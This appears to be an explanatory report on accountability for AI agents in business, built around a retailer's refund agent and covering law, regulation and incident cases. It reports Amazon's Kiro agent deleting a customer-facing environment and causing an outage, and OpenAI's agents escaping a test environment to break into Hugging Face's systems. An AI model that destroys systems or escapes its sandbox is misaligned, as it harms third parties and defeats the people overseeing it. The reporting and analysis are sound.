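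Even a fair arrangement leaves some harm that is nobody's fault. Suppose the supplier replaces the model, and the retailer tests the new one on 300 past refunds without finding an error. A model that is wrong in 0.5% of cases would pass this test about 22% of the time. It would then make about 50 wrong refunds a month, worth $3,000. Neither company was careless, so there is a culpability gap. The head still answers for the harm, because they can explain what happened, correct it and report the loss.

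Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a different objection to people who dismiss responsibility gaps. They think these people overlook the risk that designers and users won't see preventing harm as their duty. The retailer's policy error is a good example, because the head had accepted responsibility for the agent's refunds but didn't think to tell the engineer about policy 8.

### When a gap might be welcome

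In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He starts from decisions in which every option wrongs someone. Whoever makes such a decision has to live with it, so passing it to a colleague only moves the burden. Passing it to a machine might spare everyone, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the choice.

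Most refunds aren't like this, because the customer is either entitled to the money or not. Suppose, though, that the retailer also has a hardship fund of $2,000 a month for customers who missed the return deadline because of illness. If 100 of them ask for $50 each, the fund can pay only 40, and a clerk might be very glad to let an agent turn away the other 60, who also have good reasons for asking.

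Whoever set the fund at $2,000 would still be responsible for the total of 60 refusals. The agent would only spare the clerk from choosing which 60, and if it chose badly, for instance by favouring customers who write fluently, someone would need to notice and correct it. Danaher's argument therefore gives the retailer a reason to spare its clerks some painful choices, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent without an owner.

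### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

On 20 February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report in detail. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025 engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

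According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Employees described another incident involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

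Amazon replied on its website that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

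Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that it had told the *Financial Times* that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something failed elsewhere in the company, but Amazon did not explain what, if anything, had happened.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted, and didn't deny in its published reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. Suppose both sides agreed that an engineer had excessive permissions, that Kiro used them to delete the environment and that Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours. They could still disagree about responsibility, because both the permissions and the agent's decision were necessary for the outage. Narrower permissions would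 have blocked the deletion, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen another fix.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have thought it a good idea. The senior employee criticized the decision to let an agent work unattended, and Amazon's point about permissions doesn't address that criticism.

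"User error" is also ambiguous, since the user could be the engineer who ran Kiro, the person who set up the role, or the managers who let engineers use agents on live systems without a second approval. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked how many employees adopted it. If the engineer used a tool the company was promoting, with permissions the company had granted, much of the responsibility belongs to more senior people.

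After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to its live systems. This fits Amazon's explanation, because a colleague might have noticed that the role was too broad. It also means the company could have prevented the outage with a rule that no individual engineer could have introduced. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

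The team that runs Kiro's own service has since described a more cautious division of work. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), the agent investigates alarms and recommends what to do, but the on-call engineer decides, so a person has considered the particular case when acting on a recommendation. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls.

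### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, less than a month after the Kiro report, Amazon faced a similar dispute over its shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* had seen two versions of an internal document about a series of incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss it.

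Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said the engineering team's mistake did more damage than the company's systems should have allowed.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* instead blames the limits of language models, which it says predict text without understanding the world. It gives no evidence that a better model, or a person, would have realised that the wiki was out of date. Amazon's explanation is also incomplete, because an engineer who asks a tool for advice may never see the page the advice came from and so can't notice its age. Neither explanation covers whose job it was to keep the wiki current.

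### The outdated refund policy, party by party

The same question arises at the retailer, and the answer depends on what each party knew, could control and had accepted. Suppose the investigation establishes these facts:

| Party | What they knew | What they could control | What they had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner, the head of customer operations | That policy 8 had replaced policy 7, and that the agent was paying refunds | Whether the agent ran, and what the engineer heard | Responsibility for all refunds under the standing approval |
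| Engineer who configured the agent | Only policy 7 | The policy version in the agent and the gateway | Installing any version that the owner sends |
| Document owner, who edits the staff handbook | Policy 8, but not that the agent had its own copy of the policy | The handbook and its mailing list | Keeping the handbook current |
| Reviewer, who audits 99 refunds a week | Policy 8, from the email to staff | Which policy to check refunds against | Checking refunds against the rules in force |
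| Vendor of the agent software | Nothing about the change | Whether the software warns customers about old policies | Running the policy that the retailer loads |
| Model developer | Nothing about the retailer's refunds | The model | General terms of service |

The head of customer operations bears the most responsibility, having known about both the new policy and the agent and accepted responsibility for these refunds. A single message to the engineer would have been enough. The oversight is understandable, because a manager announcing a policy to staff naturally thinks of people rather than agents, but an owner's job is meant to prevent this kind of oversight.

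The reviewer was supposed to check refunds against the rules in force, but used the policy version in each refund's record and passed them all. An audit against policy 8 would probably have found the error after one week, when it had cost $4,200, and prevented the other $16,800. A message from the head on the first day would have prevented the whole $21,000 loss. The $16,800 and the $21,000 add up to far more than was lost, so they can't be the reviewer's and the head's shares of the loss.

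The engineer had the most direct control over the policy files but isn't to blame, because nobody had told the engineer about the change. If the head had sent policy 8 and the engineer had forgotten to install it, most of the blame would move to the engineer, but the head would still have to explain the loss to the finance director.

The document owner did the agreed job, but might have found the problem by asking where else the retailer kept copies of the policy. It would be harsh to fault the owner for not asking, unless the retailer had requested a list of those copies. The vendor and the model developer aren't responsible either, since the agent applied the policy it was given. The answer would differ if the vendor had sold the retailer a feature to fetch each new policy automatically and it had failed.

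At the retailer, no one's job description included updating the agent when a policy changed. Such an omission can leave a gap in responsibility if everyone points to their own list of duties. The head had the authority to assign the task and had accepted responsibility for the refunds, so the head is also responsible for failing to assign it.

### Calculating who caused the harm

Software may be able to do part of this analysis. Audita, the auditing system that Du and Chen published in August 2026, uses agents' signed messages to calculate how much each participant contributed to a harmful outcome. Someone first defines the outcome, such as "the agent refunded an appliance returned after day 14". Audita then finds the messages that led to it and discards any that had no effect, such as a proposal that the gateway blocked.

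For each remaining message, the system asks whether the outcome would still have occurred without it, and reruns the events to check. Sometimes several messages must change together before the outcome disappears, or Audita has to hold others fixed to reveal a message's effect. The degree of responsibility is

*ρ* = 1 ÷ (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where |*X*| is the number of messages that must change and |*W*| is the number held fixed. Suppose the gateway pays if either of two checking sub-agents confirms a return, and both wrongly confirm it. Changing one message makes no difference, but changing both prevents the payment. With |*X*| = 2 and |*W*| = 0, each sub-agent's degree is ½.

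The outdated policy gives a different result. The agent would not have proposed the refund under policy 8, and a gateway with policy 8 would have blocked it, so each has a degree of 1. The warehouse worker who scanned the parcel also has a degree of 1, despite doing exactly what the job required, because the gateway pays nothing without a scan.

Du and Chen therefore separate causation from culpability. Following the law of negligence, their system reports which duties each participant had, whether they breached one, whether the breach contributed to the outcome and how much harm resulted. The warehouse worker caused the refund but breached no duty, so Audita would report them as involved but not culpable. A person can also breach a duty without affecting the outcome, for example by skipping an audit in a week without errors.

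The researchers tested this separation by having an attacker make an innocent participant a real cause of harm. The attack succeeded in all 600 simulated incidents, and Audita never found the innocent participant culpable.

The researchers also tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. The researchers introduced faults, and in 138 of 145 failures a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator should have caught the solver's mistake. The usual method, in which a language model reads the log and picks one agent to blame, had an average error of 0.589 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Audita's average error was 0.159, even without access to the correct answers.

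Audita's error was zero in simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. The tests also included 300 accidents with no culprit. Audita blamed nobody for these, while the language models named someone every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. A retailer that asks a chatbot who was to blame can therefore expect a name even if nobody was at fault.

Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies, so these scores measure how accurately the software applies the theory, not whether the theory is right about blame. The method also needs to rerun events exactly, which is usually impossible when the model runs on a supplier's servers. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, and the language models did so 41% to 51% of the time.

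Audita's biggest limit is that people must first decide who has which duty and write it down. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. At the retailer, the agent followed policy 7 as instructed. If the list of duties doesn't include updating the agent, Audita can't find anyone culpable for the failure to update it. If the list gives that duty to the head of customer operations, Audita can treat the missing message to the engineer as both a cause and a breach. It correctly treated omissions this way in 74 simulated accidents in which a worker was hurt because nobody had ordered a machine to stop. Du and Chen intend Audita's findings as evidence for people to weigh.

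### Naming an owner who can stop the agent

Every standing approval should have a named owner with enough power to be fairly held responsible. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing the work among leaders, who set the permitted uses and limits; product teams, who build, test and monitor the agent; security teams; and users, who follow the rules and report problems.

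IMDA's worked example comes from PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, and describes an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the agent. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the agent and watches for changes to the model, and employees check the drafts before using them. The retailer can copy most of this, but no employee checks each refund before it is issued, so the owner and the reviewer have to make up for the missing check.

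| Role at the retailer | Duty | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, the head of customer operations | Answer for the refunds, read a weekly report, and send the engineer every policy change before it takes effect | Stop the agent without asking anyone, and refuse to renew the approval |
| Engineer | Install the change in the agent and the gateway, and confirm this to the owner | Delay a change that fails its tests |
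| Reviewer | Check a weekly sample against the policy supplied by the owner | Suspend the agent, and report directly to the finance director |
| Clerk on night duty | Respond to alerts | Stop the agent, but not restart it |

The night clerk needs the power to stop the agent because faults can occur when the head is away. If the agent started paying the maximum of 40 refunds an hour at 3 a.m., averaging $60 each, it would pay out $14,400 by the time the head arrived at 9 a.m. The clerk should be able to stop it without fear of punishment for a false alarm, which would delay only about 14 legitimate refunds an hour.

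An owner also needs time to do the job. If each weekly report takes half an hour to read and follow up, a manager who owns two approvals spends an hour a week on them. A manager who owns 40 would need 20 hours, and would probably start signing renewals unread. The organisation would then be rubber-stamping policies instead of individual refunds.

The owner should be senior enough to stop the agent without asking permission, even on the busiest day of the year. If the owner would need the sales director's permission, the sales director is the real owner and should be named on the approval.

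### Settling duties with suppliers

An owner inside the company can't control a model that belongs to someone else, so the retailer has to get some of that control by contract. IMDA says the companies involved may include the model developer, the platform provider, the provider of the agent system, and the providers of the tools it connects to. One company may fill several of these roles. IMDA advises deployers to make each party's obligations clear, especially on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the project if important gaps remain. If a supplier won't provide features such as logs of tool calls, the deployer can look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

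The retailer's contract could require the vendor to give 14 days' notice before changing the model, so that the engineer has time to test the new version and the owner can decide whether to continue. Without that notice, the head would be accepting responsibility for an agent that the vendor could replace without warning. The contract could also require the vendor to report any fault that affects payments within a day, keep its records for an agreed period and help with investigations.

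The contract should also specify who pays for which errors. Suppose the vendor charges $1,000 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees, or $12,000. The agent can pay out $30,000 in a day, so one day of wrong payments caused by the vendor's software could leave the retailer with a loss of $18,000. The retailer can negotiate a higher liability limit, buy insurance or lower the agent's daily limit to $20,000. The lower daily limit would reduce the uncovered loss to $8,000, but the agent would reach it on a busy day.

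A contract of this kind divides the cost between the two companies. The customer waiting for $48 has probably never heard of the vendor and will call the retailer. The retailer therefore needs someone on the phone who can look up the refund, explain it and correct it.

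## What law and regulators require of the deploying organisation

The law determines what the retailer owes a customer whose $48 is missing and what a regulator can demand to see. Many of these laws are older than AI agents. The retailer's contract with its vendor settles how the two companies share a loss, but it doesn't change the retailer's legal duties.

Some laws require an organisation to keep records of what its systems did, some entitle people to have a human review a decision, and some determine who pays for harm. An organisation can meet one of these duties and fail another. A lender with perfect logs may still have denied an applicant the human review the law requires, and a retailer that reviews a decision carefully must still repay any money it owes. These duties can apply even if nobody was morally to blame.

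Singapore's framework specifically covers agents, but it is voluntary. The binding rules in Europe and the United States mostly depend on what is being decided and where, so a refund and a loan can fall under very different laws even if the same agent handles both.

### The right to have a person reconsider a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and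 contest the result.

Article 22 doesn't always require case-by-case approval. Under the contract exception, an agent might lawfully refuse a loan without anyone approving the decision first, as long as a person reconsiders the refusal if the applicant asks.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk click "refuse" after the software has decided. For the clerk's involvement to count, the clerk must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, set a similar test. A clerk's review that lasts eight seconds per case would probably not meet any of these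 three standards.

In the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about the applicant from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

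The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it hadn't made.

The same division of work is common with agents. If a vendor's agent scores applicants and a retailer's employees follow the scores, the vendor may legally be the decision-maker. The court did not say what percentage of scores employees must follow for their reliance to count as strong. Employees who rarely overrule the agent may still have studied every file, so the retailer would need evidence of how they reviewed the cases.

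A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. An account that an agent writes after the customer complains wouldn't meet this standard unless the record supports it.

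The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 and make the contract exception easier to use, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on that exception.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires certain organisations to keep an AI system's logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or credit assessment. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery, or safety components of those products.

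The Act divides duties between the deployer and the provider. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor its operation |
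| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies the purposes of the logs but not the fields they must contain. A log might meet the Act's requirements and still omit the policy version or the approver's name, which would leave an auditor unable to check whether some of the deployer's own rules were followed. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it ties the amount of oversight to the risk and doesn't require approval of every action. Standing approval can therefore be lawful for a high-risk system, provided the people overseeing it can actually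 intervene.

None of these four articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervision were running late. National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III systems, including those that assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

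The Act also largely exempts private companies' high-risk systems that are already in service when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A credit agent launched before December 2027 could therefore be exempt, but might lose the exemption when the company next replaces the model. It also remains uncertain which systems count as high-risk, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

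Some parts of the Act already apply to ordinary agents. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the transparency duties start. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy, although the European Union has dropped the stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of it. National authorities supervise most deployers.

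The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article entitles people to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on an Annex III system. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the section that determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A cautious lender would provide explanations now, particularly since other laws already require them.

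### How long to keep the record

The minimum periods vary widely.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU, once the duty applies | Six months |
| US consumer credit applications, under Regulation B | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
| US brokers' records of individual orders | Three years |
| US brokers' daily ledgers of trades | Six years |

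Keeping logs for six months is often not enough to settle a dispute. If an agent refuses a loan in January and the applicant complains in September, the deployer may already have deleted the log without breaking the AI Act. A customer in England usually has six years to sue over a broken contract, and one in California has four if the contract is in writing.

The retailer can afford to store its refund records for six years, but the GDPR does not allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The retailer could reasonably keep amounts, times, rule results and approvals for six years, and delete customers' messages after one year unless a case is still open. It would have to write down its reasons for both periods.

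American courts can penalise a company that fails to preserve relevant electronic evidence once it should expect litigation, so scheduled deletion of that evidence has to stop at that point. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The retailer therefore needs a way to suspend deletion of the records for one refund, and everything linked to it, on the day a serious complaint arrives.

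### What securities regulators learned from Knight Capital

For decades, stock markets have allowed machines to commit a firm's money without case-by-case approval. The most instructive failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

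In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and hadn't retested the function.

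On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached that server. It kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders, and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to a Power Peg error, but staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that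 worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, less than two years earlier. The rule requires a broker to have automated controls that can reject an order before it reaches the market, and it makes senior management responsible for those controls. It doesn't require a person to approve each order.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had | Closest match for the refund agent |
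|---|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits | A $2 million limit on the account that filled up, with no power to block orders | $30,000 a day, enforced by the gateway |
| Block erroneous orders, such as those that are too large or duplicates | No comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it | $200 per refund, and a clerk for any second refund on an order |
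| Keep a written description of the controls | An inadequate description | The standing approval, with a list of what enforces each line |
| Review the controls regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | A certificate that didn't confirm compliance with the required parts of the rule | Renewal by the owner every six months |

With limited exceptions, the broker must also have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't simply trust a limit set by its customer or a software supplier. Likewise, the retailer shouldn't simply trust a limit built into its vendor's agent.

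Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* also records a censure and a requirement to hire an independent consultant. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. It was imposed for lacking reasonable controls, so a firm with good controls could in principle suffer a large loss without breaking the rule.

Trading firms also have stricter record-keeping duties than most deployers of agents. Since 2023, US brokers have been allowed to keep electronic records in a form that can be altered, but only if a time-stamped audit trail preserves every change and, where applicable, identifies who made it. EU rules on algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for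 each order.

This model transfers well to payment limits, duplicates and emergency stops, because a program can test them. It is less useful for judging whether a parcel contains the right kettle or whether a customer's excuse is true. Software can check almost everything in an order to buy 100 shares, but not in a refund claim.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price and applied after flying. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

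Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so the airline couldn't dispute what the chatbot had written.

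The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, it is hard to see why a company would have a better defence for an agent it authorised to pay or refuse money. American law has long treated automated contracts in a similar way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

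Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. For example, if a vendor's bad update caused a loss, a retailer can present the logs that show it.

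The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A deployer may become a manufacturer if it builds or substantially modifies an agent, but not merely by using one.

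The directive also lets someone who presents a plausible claim ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. A company could therefore lose a case because it can't produce a log.

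However, few business losses qualify. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used for professional purposes or for purely financial loss. A person whose agent deleted family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS could not have claimed for its customers' reservations. The directive does not cover a wrongly refused $48 refund either. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

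Other governments are still deciding what to do. An Australian parliamentary committee tabled its final report on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold people or companies accountable when agents carry out tasks for which they would otherwise be responsible. This recommendation to the government is not law, and as summarised it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

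The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. For now, a deployer's protection depends largely on what it can negotiate.

California's suit against OpenAI will test how courts treat a developer whose own agents cause harm. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state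 thus bases OpenAI's responsibility on its decision to run the agents, regardless of the agents' own decisions.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up related profits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) adds that the state seeks civil penalties. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

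### Applying the rules to the refund agent

Suppose the retailer sells in the United States and the EU. Its refund agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list refunds. The Act therefore won't require the retailer to keep the agent's logs, even after December 2027. Customers who chat with the agent must be able to tell that it is an AI system.

The retailer still needs records for other reasons. Under the GDPR it must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, and it normally has one month to answer a customer who asks for a copy of their data. It also needs evidence in case a customer sues.

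Article 22 is unlikely to restrict payments, since a customer who gets the full amount has little to contest. It is less certain whether it restricts refusals. Withholding money that a customer is legally owed may affect them significantly, but $48 matters far more to some people than to others. The retailer avoids most of this uncertainty by sending all 200 proposed refusals a month to a clerk, provided the clerk looks at the evidence and can overrule the agent.

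Consumer law also sets a deadline for refunds. People in the EU can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. The seller must repay them within 14 days of hearing that they have cancelled, although it may wait until it receives the goods or proof that the customer has sent them. If a broken scanner left the clerks with 900 of these refunds, clearing them at 440 a month would take about two months, so many customers would wait longer than the law allows. The retailer would need more clerks to solve this, not a slower agent.

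The retailer pays for the agent's mistakes. It already bears the $21,000 cost of the 350 refunds the agent made under the outdated policy. If the agent had also told those customers that they had 30 days to return an appliance, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would make it very difficult for the retailer to demand the money back.

### What changes when the agent refuses credit

Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay for large purchases over 12 months. A second agent receives 1,000 applications for this credit a month and refuses 200 of them. It may use the same model, gateway and log format as the refund agent, but the retailer's legal duties are much heavier.

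| Duty | Refund agent | Credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Uncertain for small refusals; no general duty to review payments | EU applicants can obtain it when the agent assesses their creditworthiness |
| Explanation | Whatever contract and consumer law require | Reasons for a refusal in the US; an explanation of the assessment on request in the EU |
| AI Act logs | No specific duty | At least six months, from 2 December 2027 |
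| Other AI Act duties | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; support staff literacy | Also assign trained overseers, inform applicants and assess the effect on their rights, from the same date |
| Paying for errors | Money owed to the customer | Possible compensation and penalties under data protection, credit and discrimination law |

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives applicants the clearest right to a review. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for an explanation, express a view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

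Reviewing all 200 refusals at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If only 60 applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take 20 hours. If the retailer has a valid basis for automated decisions under Article 22, it could therefore wait until the agent has refused an application and review the refusal only if the applicant asks.

In the United States, Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, which must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender therefore has to base its letter on the factors and rule results that the system recorded when it made the decision, not on an explanation the model writes afterwards.

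The retailer also has to check whether the agent treats some groups unfairly, which can be difficult without data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The GDPR normally restricts the use of such sensitive data, but the European Union has now extended an exception to deployers. They may use it to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. The retailer would need to keep the agent from accessing this data, so that the data can't influence later refusals.
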